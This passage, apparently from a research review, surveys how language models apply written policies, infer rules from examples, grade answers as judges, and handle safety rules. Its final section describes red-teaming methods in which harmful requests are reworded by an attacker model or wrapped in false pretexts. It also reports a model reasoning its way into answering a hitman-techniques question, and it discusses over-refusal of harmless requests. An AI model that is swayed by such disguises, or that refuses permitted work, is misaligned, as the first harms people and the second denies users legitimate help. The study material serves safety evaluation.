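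Their pairs also changed the facts and kept the rule the same, the reverse of PolicyShiftBench. A model could learn how a deadline usually affects a payment and get every such pair right without reading the rule. The researchers say a test that changes only the rule would be decisive, but they haven't run that one either.

### Which edits get through

Edits that make a whole policy stricter or more lenient are probably the safest. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small general models judge records of agents' behavior. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

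Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation they saw when repeating identical prompts. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front. The smallest effect of a real policy change was more than three times the largest effect of a cosmetic one, so their figures don't support their conclusion that the models react about equally strongly to both. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and larger model, showed no changes beyond the usual variation under the cosmetic rewrites.

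Removing one rule from a list is a much smaller edit, and classifiers follow it less reliably. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took cases that violated a rule, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 82% of cases when it reasoned first and in 64% when it didn't. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to enforce user-written policies, did so in only 36%. The 64% is hard to interpret because Qwen3-4B without reasoning caught few violations in the first place. Qwen3-4B with reasoning and DynaGuard detected violations about equally well with the full policy, so the comparison between them is more informative. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

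The problem is worse for guards trained under one policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labeled the same images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that prohibits even a kiss. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6% on its developers' benchmark but 32.8% across these five policies, where the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7%. Under a policy that explicitly allowed educational displays of firearms, QwenGuard still marked a revolver in a museum case as unsafe. When asked a multiple-choice question about the number of cars in a street scene, it returned a safety assessment.

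Piao and colleagues also trained the same general model with reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data, and it scored 45.6%. So the data alone can't explain QwenGuard's rigidity, and the training method seems to matter too. But this model, SafeGuard-VL-RL, later got only 4% of the pairs right on PolicyShiftBench. It had lost less of its general ability than QwenGuard but still judged most images the same way whichever policy it received.

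## Inferring a rule from examples and then applying it

Many organizations have a record of past decisions but no written policy. A model that works from the record has to infer the rule before it can apply it.

A toy rule shows how these two abilities come apart. Suppose "wudsy" is an invented word for any object whose color is in the minority in its set. A learner sees three sets:

| Set | Objects | Wudsy |
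|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red circle, red square, blue triangle | Blue triangle |
| 2 | Green square, green triangle, blue circle | Blue circle |
| 3 | Two blue squares, red triangle | Red triangle |

"Blue" fits the first two sets as well as the real rule does, and the third set eliminates it. But the list "blue triangle, blue circle or red triangle" still fits every label. If the next set has two blue circles and a green square, the real rule picks the square, but the list picks the circles and so gets all three objects wrong.

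One model might pick the green square but be unable to explain the choice, much as people notice grammatical mistakes they can't explain. Another might state the minority rule but miscount the colors in a set of nine. A third might never infer the rule from examples but apply it perfectly once someone states it.

### People and models on 112 rules

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested models on a task that psychologists had given to people in 2016. Participants saw one to five objects at a time, guessed which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word, and were told the right answers after each set. Each rule had 25 sets, about 75 objects in all, and about 22 people tried each rule. The models got text descriptions of the objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", along with the correct labels for all earlier sets.

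Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, such as "blue or small". The other 78 mostly compare an object with the rest of its set, such as "the only blue object". The table shows percentage accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has seen the most evidence.

| | Rules about the object itself | Rules that need the rest of the set | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
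| People | 93.2 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 | 84.0 |

The best models labeled objects about as well as people did, but stating the rule was much harder. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write its current rule before labeling each new set, and they counted the final rule as right if it reproduced every label so far. GPT-4's final rule was right for 15 of the 34 simpler rules and for none of the other 78. For the rule "one of the smallest", GPT-4 wrote "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))", which accounted for only 35% of the labels. As in the toy example, this is a list built up from objects that happened to be wudsy.

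GPT-4's labels matched the rule it had just written for about 96% of objects, so it was usually applying a wrong rule consistently. This doesn't show that it uses the same rule when it isn't asked to state one. Having to state a rule lowered its accuracy by about 5 points on both kinds of rule, which suggests that it had been using something it couldn't put into words. We can't say whether people would do better, because the 2016 participants described their rules too vaguely to compare.

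The researchers also asked whether a model learns the way people do. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B to predict what share of people would call each object wudsy, then tested it on new objects for the same rules. Its predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers. A version fine-tuned on the correct labels was more accurate, at 92.7%, but explained only 57.6% of that variation. The first version had evidently learned people's mistakes too.

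The model might have fitted people's answers by memorizing something about each rule, so Loo and colleagues repeated the training without 20 of the rules. On those 20, the model fitted people's answers about as well as a model trained on all 112. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 rules share parts with the others. The paper's example of an unseen rule is "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both. This rule picks out the same objects as "not (circle xor blue)", which was in the training set.

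Two further rules used the idea of a minority or majority color, which appears in none of the 112. On these rules, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original. Adding the minority rule to the training raised the fit on the majority rule from 0 to only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. Although each rule had just one list of objects, the result suggests that the model could recombine familiar parts but had trouble with a new one. A policy that depends on a feature the model wouldn't normally consider may be just as hard to learn from cases.

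### Good rules, badly applied

In 2023, language models' weak point seemed to be applying rules. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules for a set of examples. A program tested each rule against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one after seeing which examples it got wrong. In one task, MiniSCAN, the learner sees 14 invented commands with their translations into sequences of actions and has to translate new commands.

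With five proposals per round and up to three rounds, GPT-4 wrote rules that translated every new command correctly in 85% of the tasks when a program applied them. When GPT-4 applied its own rules, the share fell from over 80% to almost zero. Without writing any rule, GPT-4 got 61.7% of the individual commands right but never a whole task. For a team that wants similar cases treated alike, whole-task accuracy matters more than accuracy on individual commands.

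Written rules weren't always better. On small puzzles with colored grids, GPT-4 got 33.1% of the answers right when it worked straight from the examples and 18.7% when a program applied the rules GPT-4 had written. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on patterns that a model may match more easily than it can describe.

The gap between the near-zero score on MiniSCAN and the 96% on the wudsy task probably reflects how different the rules were. Checking whether an object is small and blue takes one step. MiniSCAN's rules have to be applied repeatedly, sometimes to their own results, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Most content policies are more like the wudsy rules, though nested exceptions make a policy more like MiniSCAN's rules.

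Newer models have narrowed the gap with people more in applying a rule than in stating it. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, on a text adventure in which a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. The model has to infer this rule from accounts of earlier fights, mixed with irrelevant accounts, then buy the right weapon and travel to the castle. The accounts always contain enough information to recover the rule, unlike the marketplace's four listings.

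People beat the strongest model by 13% on average at finishing the quests efficiently, and by 30% at stating the rule. On some weapon tasks, the strongest models did almost as well as people. They struggled more when the rule determined a hidden step, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying the weapon. Methods meant to improve rule-finding did not reliably help there. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones had little effect, unlike in the codebook tests, perhaps because even a meaningful name like "ranger" gives no hint about weapons.

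Only seven people took part in the comparison, and a model can win without knowing the rule, although the efficiency score penalizes trying every weapon. Zheng and colleagues warn that some successes may come from other cues in the text. They also didn't repeat the 2023 test, in which GPT-4 had a program to correct its proposals. So the results suggest that stating a rule is harder than following it, but they don't show that current models never break a rule they have stated.

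### How much of a criterion fits into words

Spangher and colleagues, whose models reconstructed instructions from labeled texts, scored the results in bits. The receiver, the model that writes the instruction, sees 30 texts that the transmitter has labeled, and the transmitter then follows the instruction on new texts. The score, called recovery, is the mutual information between the transmitter's original labels and its new ones:

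I(m; m′) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts that get label a under the original criterion and label b under the reconstructed one. The result is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and 1 bit if they match perfectly and half the texts are labeled yes. If nearly every text is labeled no, the result is close to 0 even when the labels match perfectly.

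The 1,270 criteria came mostly from creative and professional writing, and the researchers tested them on 14 models of different sizes. For 321 criteria, recovery reached the level of simple rules that a program can check. For another 884, recovery was still rising with the models' ability, and for the remaining 65 it plateaued below that of the simple rules. Many of those 65 depend on an author's identity or a community's in-jokes. Other ways of ranking the models' ability would put 12 or 273 criteria in this last group.

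In one test, the researchers tried adding examples to the definitions of 236 criteria, and average recovery rose from .046 to .048 bits. For a criterion that splits the texts evenly, .046 bits means that the two sets of labels agree on about 63% of texts, and the extra .002 raises that by less than half a percentage point. But 131 of the criteria received no examples, because the selection program kept an example only if it moved a small model's labels toward the labels that two larger models agreed on, and often none did. Even if the whole gain came from the other 105 criteria, they would have gained only about .004 bits each on average.

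The table shows that other ways of choosing examples did little better.

| Examples added to the definition | Number of criteria | Average change in recovery (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five, chosen to move a small model toward larger ones | 236 | +.002 |
| Six texts that the reconstructed rule labeled most differently | about 150 | +.001 |
| Three pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels | about 120 | +.004 |
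| Six texts that Llama 70B selected in trial runs | 48 | +.028 |
| Four random texts with the transmitter's own labels | 449 | +.006 |
| Four short examples that the transmitter wrote | 449 | about 0 |

The fourth row looks promising, but the evidence is weak. On the half of those 48 criteria that had leveled off, six randomly chosen texts gained about .014 bits, compared with only about .002 on the other half. The selected texts did better than the random ones on both halves, but with so few criteria, each lead was within the margin of error.

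The models did use the examples. Swapping the headings so that the "yes" examples appeared as "no" lowered Llama 70B's recovery by about .013 bits. The random examples mostly kept it from answering no every time. With the definition alone, Llama 70B rejected every new text on 121 of the 449 criteria. With four labeled texts, it accepted some texts on 39 of these. The examples seem to have taught it more about how strict to be than about what the criterion meant.

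In a further test, the receiver passed on examples instead of a written rule. Llama 70B recovered .043 bits from the rule, .030 from four examples and .036 from all 30 texts that the receiver had read. The rule summarizing the 30 texts therefore conveyed more than the texts themselves. When the labels on the four examples were shuffled, the model still recovered .025 bits, so most of what the examples conveyed didn't depend on the labels, as in the early experiments with random labels.

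### Rules written from past cases

If rules work better than many examples, a team could have a model turn the team's past cases into rules. Ray and Goyal (2026) tried this in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, playing text games. They first checked whether the models could use good rules. Eight short rules written by people, each matched to the right type of game, raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%.

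Rules that came from the models' own failures didn't reliably help. Rules based on detailed records of each game scored 3.75 points higher than rules based on short summaries, but still 1.9 points lower than using no learned rule. Comparing two moves from the same position didn't close the gap either. A longer automatic search gained 1.25 points, well within the margin of error.

Ray and Goyal read 32 of the learned rules. Seven were sound strategies, nine were too generic to help, and sixteen were mistaken, malformed or shortcuts. They argue that a comparison between two moves shows which was better in one position, while a usable rule must also specify when it applies. The models often copied a detail of one game or turned it into advice for every game. Choosing among candidate rules was a separate problem, because a rule that improves play in one type of game can harm it in another.

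Learned rules worked better when researchers had the correct solution to each failed case. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions by calling software tools. A model compared each failed attempt with the correct one and proposed an if-then rule, which was kept only if it improved the answer to the same question. In one case, a model asked a database directly for a medieval prince's maternal grandfather and got an error. The resulting rule was to look up the intermediate relatives first.

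The researchers then pruned the collection by minimizing

α × (total length of the rules) − [k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

where the rules correct k of n past failures, p is k/n, and α sets the price of length. This removes a rule if the failures it fixes aren't worth the extra text. Oddly, the second part is also small when the rules fix almost nothing, but the search starts from a collection that already works and makes only small changes.

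The table shows percent accuracy for Llama 3.2, a small model. "Similar cases" means the prompt contained the training examples most like the new question.

| Prompt | ToolHop, random questions | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL, random questions | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Similar cases | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Learned rules | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

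Rules worked better than similar cases in every comparison, by the widest margin on ToolHop questions about tools that never appeared in training. Elsewhere the lead was 1 to 2 points. On ToolHop, rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures also raised the score of the reasoning model o1-mini from 53.2% to 57.4%, but didn't help GPT-4o.

Extracted rules are riskier for safety guards, since a guard needs to catch hazards that its past cases may not include. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict whether an agent's actions would break a safety rule. Some models got the full policy for the task, and others got only rules extracted from training cases. On simulated household tasks, models could have high accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions, particularly with extracted or generic rules. Most actions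 in those tasks are safe, so a model can score well by calling most of them safe.

### What examples can add to a definition

Examples that a model has labeled itself can't correct its reading of a definition, which probably explains most of the difference between Beno's large gains and the tiny ones here. Spangher and colleagues ran one test with outside labels. The models had to decide whether a humor piece was by a given author, after reading either a description of the author's voice or six pieces by the author and six by others. The largest Llama and Qwen models did nearly 5 points better with the pieces. Llama 8B did worse with them, which brought the overall gain across four larger models down to 2.2 points, short of the 5-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance.

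Examples also have to come from texts that contain informative cases. Using Reddit jokes, Spangher and colleagues could compute a score for only 17 of the 41 humor criteria that had leveled off. With published humor pieces, recovery for these criteria rose by .073 bits relative to comparable criteria, far more than any choice of examples had added. A collection of ordinary jokes may not include the ones that distinguish, say, parody from general silliness.

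How much information a model needs about a concept also depends on what it already knows. For "verbal economy and clarity", Llama 70B did as well when given only the concept's name as an 8-billion-parameter model did with a definition, and as a 3-billion-parameter model did with a definition and an explanation. Examples of a concept the model already knows are therefore mostly redundant.

Examples help when the next case resembles them. A vote among similar texts recovered most of the gain on the Pakistan reports, but the same kind of vote recovered almost nothing on the writing criteria, where two jokes about the same subject can differ completely in delivery. The tool-use results also fit this pattern, since past cases were least useful compared with rules when the ToolHop tools were new.

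A direct test would use criteria that models misread. The people who set the criteria would label pairs of texts, one on each side of the boundary, and the test would compare how well models apply the criteria when given those pairs with how well they do when given a definition that states the same boundary. Spangher and colleagues list a similar experiment among those they haven't run, with examples chosen to separate each criterion from the one most similar to it.

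## Model judges with rubrics and with graded examples

People graded essays, exams and chatbot answers long before models did, so schools and companies already have many examples graded by the people who set the standard. This makes grading a good place to compare written criteria with graded examples.

A model judge is a language model that grades answers written by people or by other models. Some judges score each answer, while others pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to produce training signals, as in Constitutional AI. Universities are testing them for grading exams.

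A developer can set a judge's standard with a rubric, a list of written criteria that often states how many points each is worth. Writing a rubric requires someone who can put the standard into words, but it doesn't require graded answers. The developer can instead use answers that people have already graded, either by putting a few in the prompt, training the judge on many, or using them to correct the judge's scores afterwards, which researchers call calibration.

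Graded answers can also improve the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how developers repeatedly run a judge on expert-scored answers, study where its scores differ from the experts', and revise its prompt.

### One judge under four kinds of prompt

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how the kind of prompt affects a judge's decisions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, was tested on 152 questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. There were four groups of six prompts. The first group stated the judging criterion in different wordings, the second gave rubrics, the third gave procedures for comparing two answers, and the fourth gave examples. Each prompt in the fourth group contained three examples, one for each possible verdict (first answer, second answer or tie).

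The judge voted four times on each decision, without reasoning first. In one of the study's two designs, a program drew two prompts from the same group and showed the judge each prompt with the answers in both orders. An answer won only if it got more votes than any other verdict. Otherwise the judge abstained.

Coverage is the share of questions the judge decides, and conditional accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right. Overall accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure, is the product of the two. All figures in the table are percentages.

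| Prompts | Overall accuracy | Wrong choices | Abstentions | Coverage | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 50.01 | 20.46 | 29.53 | 70.47 | 70.97 |
| Rubrics | 48.56 | 19.60 | 31.84 | 68.16 | 71.24 |
| Comparison procedures | 48.82 | 20.64 | 30.54 | 69.46 | 70.28 |
| Examples | 43.65 | 17.01 | 39.34 | 60.66 | 71.95 |

Compared with paraphrases, the examples lowered the judge's overall accuracy by about six points, but it also made fewer wrong choices because it abstained more. In 1,000 decisions, it would abstain about 98 more times, making 64 fewer right decisions and 34 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining that many more times at random would have removed about 70 right decisions and 28 wrong ones. The extra abstentions therefore fell on harder questions only slightly more often than chance, and accuracy on the questions it did decide rose by just one point.

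Nearly all the extra abstentions were two-two splits, which rose from 27.9% to 36.9% of decisions. A split consists of votes for the two answers, so the judge was not just copying the tie example. The examples made its votes depend less on the wording of the prompt but more on which answer came first. A judge that favors the first answer changes its vote when the order changes, so its four votes split.

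Feng and colleagues show the effect with an artificial judge that picks the right answer 60% of the time on average. It votes four times, twice with each answer first. If order makes no difference, the majority is right 47.5% of the time and wrong 17.9% of the time, and the vote splits 34.6% of the time. If the judge always picks the right answer when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second, its average is still 60%, but the majority is right 36% of the time and never wrong, and the vote splits 64% of the time.

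Much of the accuracy gap between examples and paraphrases depends on the rule for split votes. When Feng and colleagues broke splits with a coin toss, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

Whether to prefer the cautious judge depends on what an abstention costs. If a wrong choice costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the expected cost is

P(wrong) + c × P(abstain)

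The judge with examples has the lower cost when c is below about 0.35. If abstentions go to a person, this means the examples help only when a review costs less than about a third as much as a mistake. The break-even point is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.62.

Examples had the opposite effect on a second judge. When Feng and colleagues added three fixed examples to Gemma4-31B's prompts on 32 other questions, split votes fell from 12.1% to 4.7%. Coverage rose from 86.3% to 91.8%, while conditional accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.8%. With so few questions, the drop in split votes could be due to chance. Examples may therefore make some judges more cautious and others less so.

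### Which errors graded answers can repair

The examples in the Gemma test were very simple. One showed that 4 is a better answer than 5 to "2+2". Such examples show the judge what a verdict looks like, but contain almost no information about anyone's grading standards. People's grades of real work contain more, though how much they help depends on what kind of mistake the judge is making.

Suppose people score four summaries from 0 to 10 for completeness, meaning how many of the main points they cover. Two model judges score the same summaries. Judge A applies this definition, while Judge B treats "complete" as meaning "long".

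| Summary | People | Judge A | Judge A minus 1 | Judge B | Judge B minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, misses most points | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Short, covers half | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Very long, covers more than half | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Short, covers nearly everything | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Both judges score one point too high on average. Subtracting a point makes Judge A match the people's scores exactly, but Judge B is still off by an average of 2.5 points, the same as before. A straight-line fit, which can also stretch or compress the scale, doesn't help Judge B much either. The best one puts all four summaries between 4.8 and 5.9 and ranks the very long one last.

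Judge B needs a clearer rubric, or a graded summary in its prompt that rules out its interpretation of the rubric, such as the short summary that covers nearly everything.

The choice of measure can also hide one of these errors. Average error in points penalizes Judge A, but Kendall's tau doesn't. Tau is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Judge A's tau is a perfect 1, and Judge B's is slightly below 0.

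Model judges don't all err in the same direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were too strict. They agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the rubric items the experts marked as failed, but on only 22% to 49% of those marked as met. The judges in *CalibratedRubric* (2026) were too lenient, giving a positive label 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human graders. A team needs some human grades for its own task to know which way to correct a judge.

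### Human grades in the prompt

A few graded answers in the prompt often help, but the effect varies by judge and task. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges of school essays and of how well chatbots follow instructions, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. On instruction following, adding one good, one middling and one poor answer to the rubric raised the rank correlation with human grades (tau) from .536 to .585 for GPT-4o and from .470 to .578 for Llama. Ignoring ties, Llama ordered about 79% of pairs as people did, up from about 74%. Neither gain was statistically significant, since people had graded only 50 instructions with five answers each.

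The essay rubrics already came with 10 to 18 graded essays, and the researchers cut these to three. For GPT-4o, this lowered tau on one essay question from .437 to .387, hardly changed it on a second and raised it slightly on the third. Only the essays for the first two questions came with explanations of their scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may help more than the scores, though the rubrics also differed in other ways.

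The same edit can also help one judge and hurt another. When the rubric asked about each criterion separately, adding three graded essays and some background raised GPT-4o's tau for word choice on the first question from .452 to .554 but lowered Llama's from .547 to .507.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in a test of compliance judges. Five graded examples per criterion raised agreement with the reference labels by 5 to 12 points for three small models. A fourth model's overall agreement did not change, because a 44-point gain on one criterion offset a 30-point loss on another. The test had only 44 cases, so the smaller changes could be noise.

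A judge's scores also depend on which graded examples it sees. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) describes trying several ways to choose graded essays for the prompt. Retrieving the essays most similar to the new one worked badly, and very good or very bad examples pulled the judge's scores toward the grades of the most recent examples it had read. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay gave steadier results.

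Similar answers can still be useful if their grades differ, because such pairs show where the boundary between grades lies. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) describes a method that looks for these pairs. It significantly reduced errors between neighboring grades in physics, chemistry and teacher education. The short, complete summary would show Judge B a boundary in the same way.

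*GradeLegal* (2026) tested 27 models on German law exams and found that a structured rubric brought their grades much closer to the experts' than a sample solution did. A sample solution shows an answer that earns full marks, but it doesn't tell the grader how much to deduct for each omission.

### Training a judge on human grades

A team with thousands of graded answers can train the judge on them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges before and after such training on two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning. Two people had independently graded every student. The judges were five open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Their prompts contained the same rubric, reference solution and grading guidelines before and after training, so the comparison is between a rubric alone and a rubric plus human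 grades.

The table shows the average error, in marks, on students held out from training, averaged over the five models. The error is the distance from the average of the two human grades.

| | Computer vision (35 marks) | Machine learning (about 65 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Trained on the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| Trained on the same exam | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| Trained on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
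| Difference between the two people | 2.83 | 5.19 |

Judges trained on one exam and tested on the other improved more than half as much as judges trained and tested on the same exam. This suggests the models learned something general about how these people grade, since they had never seen the test exam's questions. But the judges trained on the other exam were further from the human average than the two people were from each other, and one model, Gemma-4-E4B, got slightly worse on the machine learning exam. Both exams came from the same university, so transfer to other institutions could be weaker.

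No single correction to the scores would have fixed these judges. With the rubric alone, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.8 marks on the computer vision exam, compared with 25.3 for human graders, and 40.5 on the machine learning exam, compared with 30.9. A correction learned on the first exam would have made the scores on the second worse. The model also gave nearly every computer vision student a similar mark, with a standard deviation of 2.1 compared with 8.0 for the human grades, so it was closer to Judge B than to Judge A.

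Training also protected the judges from careless instructions. Habibullah and colleagues added a harsh preamble that included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer vision exam, it raised the errors of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 marks out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. It improved seven of the same models on the machine learning exam, where its harshness happened to offset their generosity. After the five smaller models were trained on both exams, this preamble and two other strict ones raised their errors by at most 0.32 marks.

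Large models may not need this training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the prompt, had an average error of 1.64 marks on the full computer vision class. The small models had average errors of 1.75 to 2.01 marks after training on both exams, though on fewer students. But the university still needed some human grades to check Gemini's accuracy.

Calibrating a judge, or matching its scores to human ones, takes fewer grades than training it but transfers poorly to other tasks. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested two calibration methods. The simpler one, which only adjusts the judge's output probabilities, did almost as well with 100 graded answers as with the full training data. The other, which adds a trained layer to the judge, had an average error of 0.473 on the task that supplied its grades and 0.850 on other tasks, where the simpler method's error was 0.732. Both still improved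 on the uncorrected judge. According to *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), finding one correction that works across tasks or rubrics remains an open problem.

### When the graders disagree

All these methods treat human grades as the target, which is a problem when people disagree. After training, the exam judges' remaining errors were largest for students whose two human graders disagreed. Huynh and colleagues found the same pattern for judges with only a rubric, whose overall scores on the instruction-following task matched people's significantly better when all three human raters agreed.

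Habibullah and colleagues' test of whether a judge is as good as a person shows why more grades don't settle such cases. Because the average of two grades is an easier target than either grade alone, they compared the judge's mark M with each of the grades G₁ and G₂:

½(|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

A negative average means that the judge disagrees with the people less than they disagree with each other. After the judges were trained on both exams, the average was clearly negative in nine of ten combinations of model and exam. But if one person gives a student 20 marks and the other gives 26, any mark from 20 to 26 scores −3 on this test, including 23, which neither person gave. The test can therefore show that a judge's marks are close to the people's, but not who read the rubric correctly.

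How much graders disagree also depends on who they are. On the computer vision exam, ten fixed pairs of people graded the students, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks. A judge trained on all their grades learns a blend of their standards.

Simplifying the rubric can hide disagreement between judges and people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges matched people much better when each criterion was pass or fail (F1 of 0.72 to 0.76) than when partial credit was possible (0.53 to 0.57). Pass-or-fail grading leaves fewer ways to disagree, but it gives a half-finished answer either full credit or none. *CalibratedRubric* drops the criteria on which several judges disagree. On one benchmark this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, but the judges then graded less of the work. Part of the gain came from deciding less, as it did for Feng and colleagues'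 judge with examples.

Clearer wording doesn't necessarily help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without any human labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The same could happen with the vague principles that He, Nadeem and colleagues rewrote until one model's verdicts agreed with one another. If two graders disagree about whether broken code deserves partial credit, a model can pick one reading of the rubric and apply it to every student, but the university still has to decide which reading it wants.

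## Detailed safety rules against short rules with precedents

A chatbot applying a safety policy to its own answers can make two kinds of mistakes. It can help with a harmful request, or it can refuse a harmless one that only sounds dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a running program. Researchers call the second mistake over-refusal. A developer can try to prevent both with a detailed list of rules or with a short rule and some decided cases.

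### Training a model to reason over the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for teaching a model the text of its safety policy. Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI did not show the policy to the model being trained, which had to infer it from large sets of labeled examples. OpenAI argued that learning this way uses data inefficiently and leaves the model with a poorly placed line between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

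OpenAI first trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful without using any safety data. It then gave the model requests along with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasoned about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also see the policy, filtered out the poor answers. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining examples, so that it would learn to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score new answers against the policy.

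In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wrote a request in a simple letter-substitution code and told o1 not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request, which was for help making payments the police couldn't trace, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o and rival companies' models did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Since o1 differed from those models in other ways too, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The method also mixes learning from rules with learning from examples, because the training data consisted of worked examples whose reasoning referred to the rules.

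### Long rules or a short rule with cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method suits weaker open models. They suspected that long rule lists make such models rigid. In their example, a model with the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would turn away an instructor who wants students to practice attacking a simple website set up for the course. Courts handle such situations by reading statutes together with precedents, which show how earlier judges applied them, and Jin and colleagues proposed giving models precedents too.

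The first comparison was between two safety prompts. The long one listed twelve hazard categories, with exceptions for uses such as educational discussion and historical description, along with defaults and style rules. The model had to cite the relevant parts before deciding. The short one combined minimal rules, such as "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", with illustrative cases. With both prompts, the model had to write an analysis before its answer.

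The test used 313 harmful requests, asked directly and then disguised in two ways. In one, a second model keeps rewording the request to get past the target model's defenses. In the other, the request comes with a false pretext, for example that the user is an aspiring geopolitical analyst who needs to know how to smuggle rifles. The table shows the harm score, which runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means the model gave more useful help with the request.

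| Model | Safety prompt | Asked directly | Reworded | False pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.64 | 38.41 | 16.49 |
| | Long rules | 2.28 | 63.78 | 51.24 |
| | Short rules and cases | 0.00 | 58.22 | 48.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 1.20 | 31.59 | 35.46 |
| | Long rules | 0.52 | 50.05 | 42.01 |
| | Short rules and cases | 0.24 | 48.00 | 32.30 |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 7.02 | 69.31 | 40.30 |
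| | Long rules | 1.20 | 41.19 | 19.44 |
| | Short rules and cases | 0.24 | 38.50 | 13.53 |

The prompt with cases beat the long rules in all nine comparisons, but on direct requests the gap was only a few answers. Llama 3 8B complied with about eight of the 313 requests under the long rules, one with the cases and two with no safety prompt.

The disguised requests matter more, and Llama 3 8B handled them much worse with either prompt than with none. Its score on reworded requests, where higher is worse, rose from 38.41 without a prompt to 63.78 with the long rules and 58.22 with the cases. The two prompts' scores were much closer to each other than to the score without a prompt. The larger Llama model also did worse on reworded requests with both prompts, though the cases helped it slightly against false pretexts.

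Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, improved with both prompts. The Llama models usually answer at once, so being told to write an analysis may have let them reason their way to helping. Without a safety prompt, Llama 3 8B immediately refused a question about the assassination techniques of professional hitmen. With the long rules, it concluded that the request violated none of them and answered, calling its answer informative and educational. With the short prompt, it considered that the user might be doing research but still refused.

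Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of hazards makes a model focus on those and overlook others. That doesn't explain the hitman answer, since violent crime is first on the list. The exception for educational discussion is a likelier cause, because the model's reason for answering closely resembled it. If so, the model misapplied an exception that a different long list might not have contained.

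### Why longer rules lead to more refusals

The long rules also made all three models refuse more harmless requests. Jin and colleagues tested this with 250 such requests. They suggest that the rules drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

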